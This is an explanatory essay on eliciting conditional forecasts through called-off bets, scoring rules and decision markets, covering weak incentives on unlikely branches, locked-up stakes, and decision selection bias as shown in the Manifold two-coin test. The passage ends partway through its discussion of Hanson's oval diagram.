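# Eliciting trustworthy conditional forecasts when the condition is rare or untested

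## What a conditional forecast is and how it is settled

A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if a stated condition holds. A doctor makes one when telling a patient the odds of recovery with surgery, and a finance ministry makes one when estimating next year's receipts if a tax bill passes. Anyone can check an ordinary forecast once its date arrives, but they can check a conditional forecast only if its condition has also been met.

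A board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive would like to know what the company's shares would be worth under someone else. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (April 1996), the economist Robin Hanson suggested using a market to estimate this. It would run alongside the ordinary market in the company's stock, and its trades would be cancelled unless the chief executive stepped down within the next year. The price should therefore reflect what traders think the company would be worth under a different chief executive. Hanson argued that a price consistently and significantly above the ordinary one would be a clear signal that the chief executive should step down. The market would provide no such signal if nobody traded in it, because there would be no price.

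The event that a forecast supposes, here the dismissal, is its condition, or A. The futures in which A happens make up a branch. The trigger probability, q, is the chance that A happens. Y is the outcome of interest, such as the share price being above $100 two years from now.

### The called-off bet

Hanson's market trades whole shares, but a ticket that pays $1 if the shares are worth more than $100 is easier to follow. Suppose a trader buys one for 12 cents, and the seller must refund the 12 cents if the board keeps the chief executive.

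| What happens | Buyer pays | Buyer receives | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board keeps the chief executive | 12 cents | 12 cents | 0 |
| Board dismisses, shares beat $100 | 12 cents | $1 | +88 cents |
| Board dismisses, shares miss $100 | 12 cents | nothing | −12 cents |

The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave conditional bets three values (win, lose and void) instead of the usual two. In *Betting on conditionals*, Politzer, Over and Baratgin (2010) tested whether people think this way about conditional bets and plain "if" sentences.

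What is the ticket worth? For ordinary tickets Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, gives the standard answer: someone who puts the chance of past life on Mars at one in ten should think $1 just right for a ticket that pays $10 if there was life there. The fair price, as a fraction of the prize, is the probability. For the called-off ticket, let x be the price and let p be P(Y|A), the conditional probability, meaning the chance of Y given that A turns out to have happened. With chance 1 − q the board keeps the chief executive and the buyer breaks even. With chance q the bet stands, and then it is worth p − x on average. So the expected profit is

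q(p − x),

which is zero when x = p, whatever the value of q (so long as it is above zero). A price of 12 cents means that traders see a 12% chance of beating $100 within the dismissal branch. This assumes traders who care only about expected money and who don't mind the seller holding their 12 cents in the meantime.

The same price can be reached without a refund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* builds a conditional bet out of two ordinary ones. Suppose q is 20%. A ticket that pays $1 if the board dismisses the chief executive *and* the shares beat $100 has a fair price of 0.20 × 12, or 2.4 cents. A ticket that pays 12 cents if the board keeps the chief executive has a fair price of 0.80 × 12, or 9.6 cents. Together they cost 12 cents, and in each row of the table they pay the same as the called-off bet. In *Policy Markets*, Hanson used a similar method to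 avoid the paperwork of cancelled bets. Traders would exchange "$1 if dismissed and above $100" for "$1 if dismissed". These tickets are worth 2.4 cents and 20 cents, which again gives a ratio of 12%.

If the trade is for a share instead of a $1 ticket, the called-off price estimates the share's average value within the branch. Hanson originally compared this price with the ordinary share price, which slightly understates the difference between the branches because the ordinary price averages over both. The slides of Hanson's *Conditional Markets* instead compare the stock's value if the firm keeps its chief executive with its value if the firm dismisses them.

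### Paying for an honest number

The board could skip the market and pay a single expert according to accuracy, but some payment formulas reward misreporting. Suppose the board pays a dollar minus the distance between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if Y happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes Y has a 12% chance and reports r expects to lose 0.12(1 − r) + 0.88r = 0.12 + 0.76r of that dollar. This loss is smallest at r = 0, so the expert reports zero instead of 12%.

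A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this defect. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, define it as follows. Let s_k(r) be the payment for report r when outcome k occurs, and let p_k be the forecaster's own probability for k. The expected payment is

G(p, r) = Σ p_k s_k(r).

The rule is proper if G(p, p) ≥ G(p, r) for every report r, and strictly proper if G(p, p) > G(p, r) for every r other than p.

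The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance. For a yes-or-no question the expert receives 1 − (result − r)², and the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The expert's report r does not affect the term p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero only when r = p, so reporting p honestly is the expert's single best choice. An expert who believes the probability is 12% but reports 30% loses 0.18² on average, or about three cents on the dollar. If the board scores the forecast only when there is a dismissal, the expected loss from misreporting becomes q(r − p)². Honest reporting is still the best choice as long as q, the probability of dismissal, is above zero and does not depend on the report.

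Hanson devised the market scoring rule to score a crowd without paying each member for the same information. The market displays one current forecast. Anyone may replace it, and at settlement receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. With a one-dollar Brier score, a trader who moves the forecast from 30% to 12% collects about 7.6 cents if Y fails and owes about 28.4 cents if Y happens. A trader who believes the probability is 12% expects to gain 3.24 cents from this move. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the last one. If the opening forecast is 50%, the sponsor loses at most 25 cents, however many people take part.

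In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues call the guarantee "myopic". For any single report, a trader does best by being honest, but one who plans to return may gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

### Three questions with one wording

The question "What happens to the shares if the board dismisses the chief executive?" has at least three readings. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges them in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same three layers.

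On the conditional reading, an outsider learns that the board has dismissed the chief executive and asks how likely Y now is. This probability, P(Y|A), is what a called-off bet prices. The causal reading concerns how likely Y would be if someone brought about the dismissal by an intervention unrelated to anything else that affects the shares, which Pearl writes as P(Y|do A). The counterfactual reading applies after the board has kept the chief executive and the shares have missed $100. It concerns whether the shares would have beaten $100 if the board had dismissed the chief executive.

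An investor with no say over the board can rely on the conditional probability, but the board needs the causal one, and the two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose there are 1,000 companies like this one. In 200 of them the directors know of some trouble that outsiders can't see, and it is mostly in these firms that boards replace the chief executive. Troubled firms have a 5% chance of beating $100 whoever runs them. In the 800 sound firms the chance is 30% under the old chief executive and 40% under a new one.

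| | Boards that dismiss | Of these, beat $100 | Boards that keep | Of these, beat $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled firms | 160 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Sound firms | 40 | 16 | 760 | 228 |
| All firms | 200 | 24 (12%) | 800 | 230 (29%) |

Well-informed traders who see only the bottom row will pay 12 cents for the ticket on dismissal and 29 cents for the one on keeping. A board that followed those prices would keep its chief executive. But in this example dismissal never hurts, and it helps in sound firms. If a lottery picked which firms dismissed their chief executives, 33% of those firms would beat $100 (5% of the troubled fifth and 40% of the rest), compared with 25% of the firms that kept theirs.

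Both calculations average the same two numbers, 5% and 40%, and they differ only in the weights. The causal probability weights them by how common trouble is among all firms:

P(Y|do A) = Σ P(Y|A, z) P(z),

where z is the state of the firm, troubled or sound. The conditional probability uses P(z|A), how common trouble is among firms that dismiss, which is 80% rather than 20%. The formula for the causal probability holds only if z is the one thing that affects both the decision and the shares, and using it requires somebody to know z. Pearl's general point is that passive observation, in whatever quantity, cannot supply a causal answer without assumptions of this kind or an experiment.

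The counterfactual question is harder still. Of the 800 firms that kept their chief executive, 570 missed $100, and the question is how many of those would have beaten it under someone new. If every firm that would succeed under its old chief executive would also succeed under a new one, the answer is 76 firms, or 13%. If success under one is independent of success under the other among firms in the same state, the answer is about 215 firms, or 38%. The table and the lottery results are the same in both cases, and no experiment can rerun the same firm both ways. Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his hierarchy because a model that can be used to answer them can also be used to answer causal and conditional questions. Someone choosing what to do next can usually ignore counterfactual questions, which matter mostly to people apportioning blame, such as shareholders who sue the directors.

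### Decision markets and futarchy

Wang and Pfeiffer describe a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each option, and a decision rule, which is the announced procedure for turning the final forecasts into a choice. The simplest rule picks the option with the highest forecast. In a looser, advisory version, the board looks at the prices and can then choose any option.

Hanson described the idea in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and soon named its use in government futarchy, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. His manifesto *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare on voters' behalf, and that a proposal become law when speculators' bets clearly implied it would raise that measure. In an interview with Richard Hanania, also published as *Futarchy*, he still preferred to start with chief executives, as a smaller case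 to try before reforming a national government.

According to *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, a 2026 report from the forecasting company FutureSearch, nobody ever built the market in dismissals. FutureSearch instead put the question to an AI forecaster for eight large companies. At all eight, the median forecast for the share price in August 2029 was lower if the chief executive was replaced, for example $320 rather than $430 at Tesla and $248 rather than $271 at Boeing. An earlier FutureSearch exercise had found replacements that added value at several of these firms, but it assumed that a willing, named successor would arrive within weeks, whereas the later one assumed that the board would fire first and search afterwards. "The board dismisses the chief executive" therefore covers several different conditions, and a forecast means little until someone specifies which one applies. FutureSearch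 also forecast each company's earnings per share under both decisions, ran those earnings forecasts twice, and found the similar gaps reassuring. The similarity is some evidence against random noise, but it doesn't rule out an error that both runs share.

### Rare, untested and impossible conditions

A rare condition has a small q but has usually occurred before. Boards sometimes dismiss chief executives, so forecasters can study past dismissals, and anyone who asks the question about enough companies will see a few of the bets settle.

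An untested condition has no history, even if it is likely. If a board had almost decided to give the top job to an elected committee of engineers, q would be close to 1 and traders would expect to win or lose money soon, but they would have very little evidence to base their forecasts on. Many of the options that decision makers most want forecasts about are both untested and unlikely.

Some conditions will certainly not occur. FutureSearch left Meta out of its exercise because Mark Zuckerberg holds a voting majority and no board can remove him. When A has probability zero, the usual definition of P(Y|A), the chance of A and Y together divided by the chance of A, becomes zero over zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* points out that one can avoid this by following Popper and Rényi and treating conditional probabilities as basic. But a bet conditional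 on A is still certain to be refunded, so every price is as good as any other. A causal model of the company might yield a value for P(Y|do A), but there will never be a result to check it against.

### Three faults to look for

The first fault is that forecasters have little incentive to research an unlikely condition. The expected profit from a called-off bet and the expected penalty for a careless forecast are both proportional to q, the probability that the condition occurs.

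The problem in the example of the 1,000 firms is that the board knows something traders don't, so its decision reveals information about the shares. Hanson calls the resulting distortion decision selection bias. He says it arises when traders set a price, information then arrives, and the decision follows from that information. He thinks practical designs can avoid it. Paying traders more would not remove the bias, because 12 cents is already the right price for that bet.

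The remaining fault, steering, appears once forecasts influence the choice. Chen and colleagues note that forecasts for the options not taken become counterfactuals that nobody can score. A trader who has corrected the market's forecast for dismissing the chief executive, and has nothing to add to the forecast for keeping him or her, profits only if the board dismisses, and so has a reason to understate the shares' prospects under the present chief executive. No scoring rule removes this incentive if the board always takes the option with the highest forecast.

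## Measuring how weak the reward is on an unlikely branch

Before commissioning a conditional forecast, a sponsor can calculate whether anyone would have a reason to work carefully on it. The sponsor needs the probability q that the condition is met, a guess at how much an hour of research would change the forecast, and the price of that hour.

### What an hour of research is worth

If the sponsor applies the Brier score only when A happens, then for each dollar of prize money an error of size d costs the expert, on average,

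q × d².

If q is 2% and the error is 10 percentage points, this comes to 0.02 × 0.10² = 0.0002, or a fiftieth of a cent.

The formula still works when experts don't know how large their errors are before they do the research. Research moves the expert's probability from p to a new value p′, and the average penalty falls from p(1 − p) to the average of p′(1 − p′). The difference is the average of (p′ − p)², so d is also the typical distance research would move the forecast, up or down.

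If an hour of work costs $50 and typically moves the forecast by 10 points, it pays for itself only when the prize for a perfect forecast is at least 50/0.0002, or $250,000. If A were certain, $5,000 would be enough. The sponsor's average bill is about the same either way because there is a 98% chance of never owing the larger prize. Payments scaled by 1/q rely on this. But the sponsor must be able to pay $250,000 if A happens, and the expert must believe that the sponsor can.

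Another scoring rule would change the d² but not the q. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) recommends the logarithmic rule for markets. This rule pays in proportion to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes a forecast of 2% when the truth is 12% about six times as heavily as a forecast of 40% when the truth is 50%, while the Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. That makes the logarithmic rule attractive to someone who cares about small probabilities within the branch, but the expert still multiplies the penalty by q before deciding whether to work.

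### What a trader gives up by waiting

The formula q(p − x) for the expected profit on a called-off ticket left out the interest that the buyer could have earned elsewhere. Let m be the mispricing, meaning the gap between the price x and the probability p that the trader believes. Let i be the annual interest rate and T the number of years until the ticket pays out or the seller refunds it. The expected profit per ticket is

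qm − iTx,

so correcting the price is worthwhile only if m is greater than iTx/q.

A 50-cent ticket held for a year at 4% costs 2 cents in lost interest. If q is 50%, the price must be off by more than 4 cents before anyone gains by correcting it. If q is 2%, it must be off by more than a dollar. A 50-cent ticket can be off by at most 50 cents, so traders would leave that price alone even if they knew for certain that Y would follow A.

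| Chance of the condition (q) | Prize that covers a $50 hour moving the forecast 10 points | Break-even mispricing on a 50-cent ticket held for a year at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 2 cents |
| 50% | $10,000 | 4 cents |
| 10% | $50,000 | 20 cents |
| 2% | $250,000 | $1 (impossible) |

Cheap tickets are easier to correct upwards than downwards. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the dismissal ticket cost 12 cents and q was 20%. If the bets take a year to settle, a trader who thinks the ticket is too cheap stakes 12 cents and breaks even if it is underpriced by 2.4 cents. A trader who thinks it is too expensive has to stake 88 cents, which forgoes 3.5 cents of interest, and can expect to gain at most 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 cents even if the ticket is worthless. Traders therefore have no financial reason to push the price of an overpriced ticket back down.

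Most of this cost comes from waiting to learn whether A will happen, so an early decision reduces it greatly. If q is 2% and the board decides after one month, a buyer will almost certainly have the money back by then, and will wait the full year only if there is a dismissal. The break-even mispricing on the 50-cent ticket falls from a dollar to about 10 cents. If the board decided immediately after the betting, it would be 2 cents for any q.

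Locked-up money distorts prices even on ordinary bets. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket, a prediction market that holds traders' stakes until each question settles. For months, a ticket paying $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 cost about 96 cents. A buyer would have earned roughly 4.2% by tying up money for most of the year, so the price is compatible with near certainty. To estimate the return that traders demand for waiting, Gebele and Matthes selected markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week without a later reversal, and attributed the remaining gap below $1 mainly to the wait. Their three estimates average 3.1%, 4.4% and 6.9% a year. Near-certain tickets tend to look more underpriced the further away settlement is, and correcting for the wait removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency. They acknowledge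 that any real doubt about the outcomes would inflate the estimates, but 4% looks like a reasonable figure to use for i.

Traders who think a price is only slightly wrong tend not to trade. A study of 1,787 markets, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, found that this biases prices towards 50% when stakes earn no interest, because the likelier side costs more and so loses more buyers.

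### Trading joint contracts instead

Most of the price of a called-off ticket pays for the refund: if q is 2%, 49 of the 50 cents do, and only 1 cent buys the bet on A and Y. Traders can do without the refund by using joint contracts, as Hanson suggested in *Policy Markets*. One ticket pays $1 if A happens with Y, another pays $1 if A happens without Y, and a third pays $1 if A doesn't happen. Grainger, Sun and colleagues, in *A Simple Decision Market Model*, call a decision market of this type "joint elicitation". The conditional forecast is again a ratio of prices:

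P(Y|A) = price of (A and Y) / [price of (A and Y) + price of (A and not-Y)].

Joint tickets tie up much less money than called-off tickets. With q at 2% and a mispricing of 10 points, a trader needs 25,000 tickets to expect a profit of $50. The trader would spend $12,500 on called-off tickets and forgo $500 of interest over a year, compared with $250 and $10 for joint tickets. But a trader with joint tickets loses the whole stake if A doesn't happen, and is exposed to any error in the price of A. If A's true chance were 1% rather than 2%, joint tickets would make no profit on average, even if Y were certain to follow.

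Joint contracts also release traders' money earlier. In an example from Bailey's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a trader stakes €50 on a good outcome under option A at 50% and sells when the forecast reaches 75%. In a called-off market, the platform must hold the €25 profit until the decision because it may need to reverse the trades. With joint contracts, the trader recovers the full stake and keeps tickets that pay €25 if A happens, which can be sold at once. When q is 2%, those tickets are worth only 50 cents, so the trader sees immediately how little the correction earned. Bailey wonders whether publishing an option's low chance might do harm by telling traders that its forecast isn't worth correcting.

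The ratio is also sensitive to small price changes. If A as a whole trades at 2 cents and prices move in one-cent steps, the ticket for A with Y can cost only 0, 1 or 2 cents, so the forecast can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In general, a price step of t moves the forecast by t/q, where q is the price of A. One cent moves it by 5 points when A trades at 20 cents and by 50 points when A trades at 2. A forecast accurate to one point on the 2-cent branch would need steps of a fiftieth of a cent. Interactive Brokers prices its event contracts between 2 and 99 cents in one-cent steps, so the tickets for A with Y and A without Y would both sit at the 2-cent floor, and the ratio would be 50% whatever traders believed.

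Finer steps would not fix the distortion caused by locking up traders' money. The three joint tickets always pay $1 in total, so traders who can create or cash in complete sets will keep their combined price close to $1. If the decision is a year away and stakes earn nothing, the ticket for A not happening will sell for about 94 cents instead of 98, so the other two must total about 6 cents instead of 2. If the extra 4 cents were split evenly between them, a true conditional probability of 12% would appear as 37%. The cheap bet could also become overpriced. If the market put the probability of Y given A at 50%, someone certain that Y would follow A would pay 3 cents for a ticket worth 2.

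### Remedies that need no lottery

Paying interest on stakes directly reduces this distortion. Kalshi pays a variable 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, Interactive Brokers pays a coupon of 3.83%, and Polymarket pays 4% on selected questions. If a trader wants 4% a year and receives 3.5%, the break-even mispricing on the 50-cent called-off ticket at a q of 2% falls from a dollar to 12.5 cents. If the trader wants 7%, it is still 87.5 cents, which is more than a 50-cent ticket can be mispriced. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain tickets trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, though they caution that the two platforms differ in many ways besides interest.

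Platforms can also let one stake back bets on several branches, provided that only one branch can happen. Consider a board choosing among 50 candidates, each with a 2% chance. A trader who has found a 10-cent mispricing in each of the 50 conditional markets can cover all the bets with a single 50-cent stake, because 49 will be cancelled. The expected profit is 10 cents against 2 cents of lost interest. Hanson (2003) argued in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that if every bet needs fresh cash, a bet on a small part of the possible futures ties up about as much money as a bet on a large part, for a much smaller potential payoff. He proposed accepting earlier bets as collateral. On some questions with several mutually exclusive answers, Polymarket similarly lets traders who have bet against two answers exchange the pair for a dollar plus a claim on the rest. By Gebele and Matthes's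 formula, with five answers this should cut a 4-cent discount on near-certain tickets to 1 cent. Prices in these markets did stay closer to $1, generally more so with more answers.

Hanson points out that an ordinary market can't acquire what one person knows if everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, because nobody will take the other side. A market scoring rule solves this with a subsidized market maker that always offers a trade. In the logarithmic version, a bet on Y given A leaves the estimated chance of A unchanged, and Hanson proved that no other version has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. The market maker can also store exact probabilities, so prices don't have to move in one-cent steps.

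The subsidy has to be large, however. When q is 2%, a trader who correctly moves the forecast from 50% to 60% can expect to gain $50 only if the market maker risks losing up to about $86,000 if A happens. The trader must also deposit about $27,700 to cover the loss if A happens without Y. A year's interest on that deposit at 4% is about $1,100, far more than the expected gain. A bigger subsidy doesn't help, because the deposit grows in proportion to the gain, so the subsidy has to be combined with one of the other remedies.

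### Ledyard's experiments

Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) tested several of these designs in the laboratory in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*. They compared simple markets with two that let people trade on any joint or conditional probability. One of the two was a call market, which matches orders in batches, and the other was run by a market maker. They also had individuals report separately to a scoring rule, and combined those reports in two ways. One set-up had three subjects and three yes-or-no variables. The other had six subjects and eight such variables, which make 256 joint outcomes with an average chance of 0.4% each, so the subjects had to estimate the probabilities of many unlikely branches.

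In a related experiment, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008, *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*) put Caltech students in groups of three. In the easy version, each student privately saw a few flips of a coin that came up heads either 20% or 40% of the time, and the group had to forecast the next flip. The hard version used three coins in an unknown order, two of them correlated, with eight possible results. Each design ran for 32 periods in each version. They measured how far each design's forecast was from the one a person would make after seeing everyone's flips.

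| Design | Average error, 2 outcomes | Average error, 8 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction (an ordinary market) | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

In the poll, students stated their probabilities five times and saw the group's average after each round. All received a payment based on the accuracy of the final average, so nobody gained by misleading the others. The poll's lead over the market scoring rule with eight outcomes could easily be chance, but its lead over the auction was unlikely to be. Trading in the auction slowed from 5 transactions a minute with two outcomes to 2.6 with eight, and the two most traded tickets accounted for 46% of the trades, compared with 8% for the two least traded. The auction also mispriced three tails, even though anyone could calculate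 its probability of 24/75 without seeing any flips.

These results are evidence against running an unsubsidized market on many small branches with few traders. They are weaker evidence about the poll, because in the hard version Healy and colleagues subsidized the poll and the market scoring rule by 35 cents per trader per period but did not subsidize the other two designs. The students also didn't have to lock up money for a year, and even three heads, at 4/75, was more than twice as likely as a 2% branch.

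### Paying for the work itself

A sponsor can also pay a flat fee for an hour's research, which is worth the same to the expert whatever q is. Adding a small Brier payment keeps honest reporting the expert's best strategy. Slides by Hanson (2016) describe a project with about 300 users a month, funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, that paid users $3,000 a month (presumably in total, or about $10 each) and nothing for performance. Its successor, SciCast, planned to have ten times as many users and pay them nothing.

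A flat fee pays careless experts as much as careful ones. To guard against this, the sponsor can ask to see the experts' reasoning and can hire people with good records on questions that did settle. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) gives some support for hiring this way. Elite forecasters in that study did better than crowds three times as large, and their advantage was substantially bigger than the difference between markets and polls. It is harder to establish whether the same people are as good at forecasting options that nobody has tried, because so few of those forecasts ever settle.

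Interest, shared stakes and early decisions can make holding a bet on an unlikely branch nearly free, but they don't make researching that branch profitable. The trader with 50 candidates needs only one stake to cover them all but still has to research each one, and research on a candidate earns a return only if the board picks that candidate.

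## Checking whether the condition carries hidden information

A sponsor who pays enough for careful forecasts on an unlikely condition can still get the wrong number for a decision. In the example of the 1,000 firms, traders correctly priced the dismissal ticket at 12 cents, but dismissing chief executives by lottery would have given 33%. The numbers differed because the directors knew something the traders didn't. A similar difference can arise even when nobody has private information.

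### An election in which everyone knows everything

Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) imagines a market that opens before the 2016 US presidential election, with Hillary Clinton running against Jeb Bush. Voters want to know which of them would make a North Korean nuclear attack on an American city less likely. Kim Jong-un faces a rebellion that has a 3 in 7 chance of success, and the rebels would not launch an attack. Everyone also knows that the choice of president has no effect on whether an attack happens. There are seven equally likely futures:

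| | Clinton wins | Of these, attack | Bush wins | Of these, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim survives | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rebels succeed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All futures | 3 | 1 (33%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |

Well-informed traders will put the chance of an attack at 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins. Voters who took this as advice would elect Bush, but the choice of candidate doesn't affect the risk. If somebody installed either one, the chance of an attack would be 2 in 7, or 29%. The forecasts differ because Clinton wins more often in the futures where Kim survives, and an attack happens only in those futures.

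The misleading gap exists only while traders are waiting for news that bears on both the vote and the attack. Suppose the rebellion ends before the election and betting continues. If Kim survives, both forecasts go to 50%, and if Kim falls, both go to zero. Either way they agree, as they should.

Anders_H considers opening a separate market for each result of the rebellion and taking a weighted average of their prices: 4/7 × 50% + 3/7 × 0 = 29%. This is the earlier formula for the causal probability, with z as Kim's fate. But each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of markets. Ten factors would need 1,024 markets for each candidate, nearly all of which would end in refunds, and traders might not agree on which ten factors to use. A commenter on the post replied that far fewer can be enough if the network of causes is sparse.

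A real case from July 2026 shows how much an estimate of a condition's effect can depend on how the condition comes about. A scandal raised the market's estimate of the chance that Graham Platner would drop out of Maine's Democratic primary from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the 9-point rise by the 87-point one and concludes that Platner was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. The post states its assumption that the news affected the election mainly through the withdrawal. If the scandal also lowered any replacement's chance of winning by 5 points, the same prices would mean that Platner had been lowering the party's chance by about 16 points.

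Marginal Revolution suggests that called-off bets would have given a cleaner number without waiting for a scandal, but they might well have given a different number. When withdrawal had only a 9% chance, a scandal was one of the likelier ways it could happen. The price of a bet conditional on withdrawal would therefore have partly reflected the Democrats' chances after a scandal, while the price of a bet conditional on staying would have reflected their chances in a mostly untroubled campaign.

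### A refund that depends on the answer

Anders_H's preferred remedy was an absolute commitment to let the market choose the president, so that the rebellion could affect the choice only through the prices. The blogger Dynomight argues, starting with the example of a single coin, that this isn't enough.

Suppose a buyer thinks that a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A ticket that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose that after the sale the seller will have a laser scan the coin, and will go through with the bet only if a computer finds that heads is at least 50% likely. Otherwise the buyer gets a refund. The ticket is now worth at least 50 cents to the same buyer, who still thinks heads 40% likely. If the coin's true chance of heads is either 20% or 60%, with even odds, the bet will stand only for the 60% coin, and the fair price is 60 cents. (A buyer who is sure that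 the coin falls short of 50% expects a refund at any price.)

In a decision market, the information about the coin comes from other traders instead of the scanner. If the organizer flips the coin only when its ticket closes above 50 cents, and some traders know something about the coin, then a high closing price is evidence in the coin's favor. This evidence is less precise than a laser scan, and Dynomight expects the markup in this version to be less than 10 cents.

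The markup can also change which option looks best. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). When the market closes, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Someone choosing a coin today should choose A, but a trader who expects B's type to become public before the close should pay more for B than for A.

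Let x be the price of a ticket on B, and let c be the chance that the organizer cancels the bet if B is all tails. Assume that the organizer will certainly flip B if it is all heads. The buyer then gains 1 − x with probability 0.59, and loses x with probability 0.41 × (1 − c). The buyer breaks even when

0.59(1 − x) = 0.41(1 − c)x,

which gives

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c).

| Chance of a refund if B is all tails (c) | Break-even price of B |
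|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

So B overtakes A once traders see slightly more than a 4% chance that their bets on B will be cancelled if the coin is bad. Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix this as long as the organizer always cancels bets on low-priced options.

### The Manifold test

In 2025 Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin market on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. Under the rules, the true nature of coin B would come out 24 hours before the market closed. According to an article in the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly bid B up to 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it stayed as wide as before.

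A price of 90 cents means c was about 84% by the formula. Since the reveal was certain, c should have been nearly 100% and the price nearly a dollar. Traders may have allowed for some chance that B would stay on top even if it was all tails. Or they may have had better uses for their play money than a ticket that cost 90 cents and could gain at most 10.

Coin B turned out to be all heads, and Dynomight agreed that the closing prices reflected the true effect of flipping each coin. But that result left the all-tails case untested. In that case, B's price would have had to fall below A's before B's buyers got refunds, and the people who paid 90 cents were counting on that fall. It is also unclear how far the price would have fallen, because once traders know that B is all tails and that the organizer will cancel its bets, they lose nothing by holding a ticket at either 5 cents or 40 cents.

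The newsletter article compares the test to gerrymandering, as an abuse that a careful designer can avoid, and lists three artificial features that the test needed. Traders knew the exact odds of each coin, the organizer revealed B before the close, and the market's own price determined which coin was chosen. Only the reveal seems essential. In the scanned-coin example, a vague estimate of 40% produces the same markup, and a council that looked at the news before picking a coin would produce it too, without an automatic rule.

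Manifold users later used futarchy to play rock, paper, scissors. In each round, a user called Tumbles locked in a move and then opened a market on each of the three replies, with tickets that paid if the crowd won the best-of-seven series. The crowd played the reply with the highest price. It won 4–3, which is weak evidence because random play would win half of such series. The game's design also avoided the coin market's problem, since nobody expected the move to be publicly revealed between the trading and the choice.

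### Price, information, decision

Hanson agrees that the coin prices were badly biased and says that acting on them naively would be a mistake. What Hanson disputes is that the problem is hard to avoid. The Manifold test had decision selection bias built in, because the information came after the price and before the decision. (Hanson's own calculation allows the organizer to flip the wrong coin at the same rate whether B is all heads or all tails. On that assumption, a price of 90 cents implies an error rate of about 14%.)

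Dynomight had a second version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organizer ends the market at once. If it is 2, the organizer reveals coin B. Otherwise, trading continues for another day. The end and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so c is 50% and B trades at 74 cents on every day before the reveal. If the market ends first, the organizer flips B, even though its chance of heads is 59% and A's is 60%.

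For cases like this, Hanson would add a third option, "wait", and open a market just before each possible decision. No news could then arrive between trading and the decision, so B would trade at 59 cents. If the organizer could wait for the reveal, a ticket on waiting would be worth 83.6 cents, because there is a 59% chance that B is all heads and a 41% chance of falling back on A, with its 60% chance of paying out. Traders would still pay for the value of finding out, but through the price of waiting. However, a board that could act on any day of the year would need a great many markets, each with enough traders or subsidy to produce a sensible price.

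When the date is more predictable, the board can announce it shortly beforehand and use only the prices from just before it. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information immediately before that period, so that traders don't withhold information until it begins.

Timing doesn't help if the decision makers know more than the market. Hanson would either have them reveal what they know or let them trade. In the example of the 1,000 firms, directors could trade until the prices reflected the state of each company. Both tickets would then cost 5 cents in a troubled firm, while in a sound one the dismissal ticket would cost 40 cents and the other 30. Each board would see that dismissal does no harm and may help.

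This is a lot to ask of a board. Companies often have good reason to keep trouble quiet, and the prices would reveal it. Securities law restricts what directors can do with what they know. Directors who hold tickets also gain a stake in which option wins. Motives may be even harder to reflect in a price than facts. Suppose outsiders suspect that the chair has a grudge against the chief executive. A dismissal would tend to confirm the suspicion and suggest that the chair might damage the company in other ways. The dismissal ticket would then be cheap even if any successor would do a better job, and only the chair could correct the price.

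Hanson's remaining remedy is to condition on decisions made at random. The same post proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a futarchy would otherwise adopt.

### How often the bias reverses the advice

Hanson has said since at least the 2002 slides that the problem is uncommon. The argument rests on a diagram. One axis shows what a company's stock would be worth if the board dismissed the chief executive, and the other shows what it would be worth if the board didn't. Traders know only that the truth lies inside an oval, while the board knows the exact point and takes the better option. At the centre of the oval, the stock is worth more with dismissal. But traders price the ticket for each option by averaging over only the part of the oval where the board would take that option, and the average is higher for keeping the chief executive.

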